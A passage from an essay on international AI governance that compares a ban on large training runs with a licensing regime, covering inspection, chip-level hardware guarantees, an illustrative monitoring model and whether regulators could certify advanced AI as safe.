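Finally, steering makes the inspector's job harder. If the law forbids every training run above 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who finds a larger one has found a violation. Under a licensing regime, two runs of the same size on the same chips could differ in legality because of their methods or the quality of their safety tests, so the inspector would need to see much more of the work. Licensing therefore makes legal and illegal AI harder to tell apart, which is one of the conditions that push a technology into Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. Plan A is meant to avoid this by publishing the work, but an ordinary licensing regime would leave it secret.

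### Rules inside the chips

Hardware might take over some of the inspectors' work. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or restrict what it could do in future.

They distinguish between verification-based agreements, in which the processors provide evidence of compliance and governments respond to violations, and ruleset-based agreements, in which the processors enforce the agreed rules directly. The parties to a ruleset-based agreement can change the rules by sending approved updates.

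The difference affects how much the first country to defect can gain. If its chips only report what they do, it can start forbidden training on all of them as soon as it no longer cares about being caught. Its gain is whatever it can achieve before the others react. If the chips enforce the rules, it first has to defeat the protection on enough of them for a large training run. That takes time and may set off alarms, so the others have longer to respond.

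Automatic rules could also hold back countries that want to respond to cheating. If every country's chips were subject to the same limit, those countries would need their own chips released before they could restart their programmes, and a cheater with a veto over updates could block the release. The rules would therefore have to specify in advance when a violation frees the other parties from the limit, and the system would have to identify the violation correctly.

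Aarne and Petrie would test a random sample of finished devices in great detail, perhaps one in every thousand. If a country tried to get 1,000 compromised devices through the factory, the test would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 10,000, detection would be almost certain. Large-scale cheating at the factory would therefore be risky, but the test would not detect tampering after delivery.

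The hardware is better at preventing forbidden training than at protecting an existing model. A country needs to compromise many chips to train a frontier model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system. Under a licensing regime, the models worth stealing would improve every year, while under a ban a thief could get nothing better than the models that existed when it began. Supporters of steering have to weigh that advantage of a ban against the smaller temptation to build in secret under licensing.

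### How the effects add up

Gan's formula for monitoring can combine these effects, though the numbers here are illustrative and nobody has estimated them for a real agreement. In his baseline, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, after subtracting a loss of 0.2 from pausing. If steering removed this loss and added 0.1 in benefits from better AI, cooperation would be worth 2.8, and the monitoring needed would fall by about half, from 0.032 to 0.017 findings a month.

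If the response window also fell from 12 months to six, the saving would disappear:

| Agreement | Value of cooperating | Response window | Findings needed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 2.5 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| Steering | 2.8 | 12 months | 0.017 |
| Steering with a shorter window | 2.8 | 6 months | 0.033 |
| Steering with a shorter window and more risk | 2.5 | 6 months | 0.064 |

Steering would keep a small advantage in the third row, because countries would give up more for monitoring to preserve a more valuable agreement. They would accept up to 0.067 findings a month, compared with 0.056 under the ban. The shortest window at which they could agree would fall from 6.9 months to about three.

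The last row adds the danger of the permitted work. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 10% while both countries pause. Each extra percentage point lowers the value of cooperating by 0.03, so lawful development that raised the chance to 20% would cancel the whole gain from steering. With the shorter window as well, deterrence would require 0.064 findings a month. That is more than the countries would pay for, so they could not reach an agreement.

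The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether permitted development is nearly as safe as a halt. If it is, countries have more to lose by cheating, and milder enforcement may be enough. If permitted development adds even ten points of risk, steering loses that advantage.

### Who could certify that a system is safe?

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody can yet tell whether such development would be safe. Scher and colleagues write that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values", and that this includes regulators and any international standards body. Engineers can't read a model's goals from its weights or set those goals by editing the weights by hand. Users can still find prompts that make frontier models produce what their developers tried to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers can't solve these easier problems, an official has no sound basis for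 declaring a much more capable system safe.

Supporters of licensing can answer that the burden of proof would be on the company. An authority that did not know how to certify a system would refuse the licence, which would have the same effect as a ban. If safety research later succeeded, companies could continue without waiting for Congress to repeal a law or for governments to negotiate a new treaty. A country would also have less reason to cheat if it expected to be able to develop such systems legally later.

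This is a good answer if the authority is strict, but its officials would be under great pressure to be lenient. They would be judging companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, often using evidence the companies had produced, while their own governments worried about China. They might treat the absence of a proven danger as proof of safety. A simple prohibition would leave less room for that kind of mistake, although politicians under the same pressure could weaken or repeal it.

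The other reply is that a regulator could certify superintelligence in stages. It could allow a modest increase in capability, see how the new systems behaved and tighten the rules if something went wrong. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on such gradual progress, with researchers everywhere able to examine the results. Scher and colleagues object that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, the safety of earlier stages would be little evidence that the next one would be safe.

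Under a ban, governments that hoped to build superintelligence one day would still eventually need to certify that it was safe. The Statement on Superintelligence would end its prohibition only after a broad scientific consensus on safety. Postponing that decision helps if researchers can make progress by studying existing models and running smaller experiments. It helps less if they need more capable systems to discover what goes wrong, because a long ban might then leave them little better prepared while hidden projects became easier to run. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from weaker systems, and the case for permitting further development depends partly on the answer.
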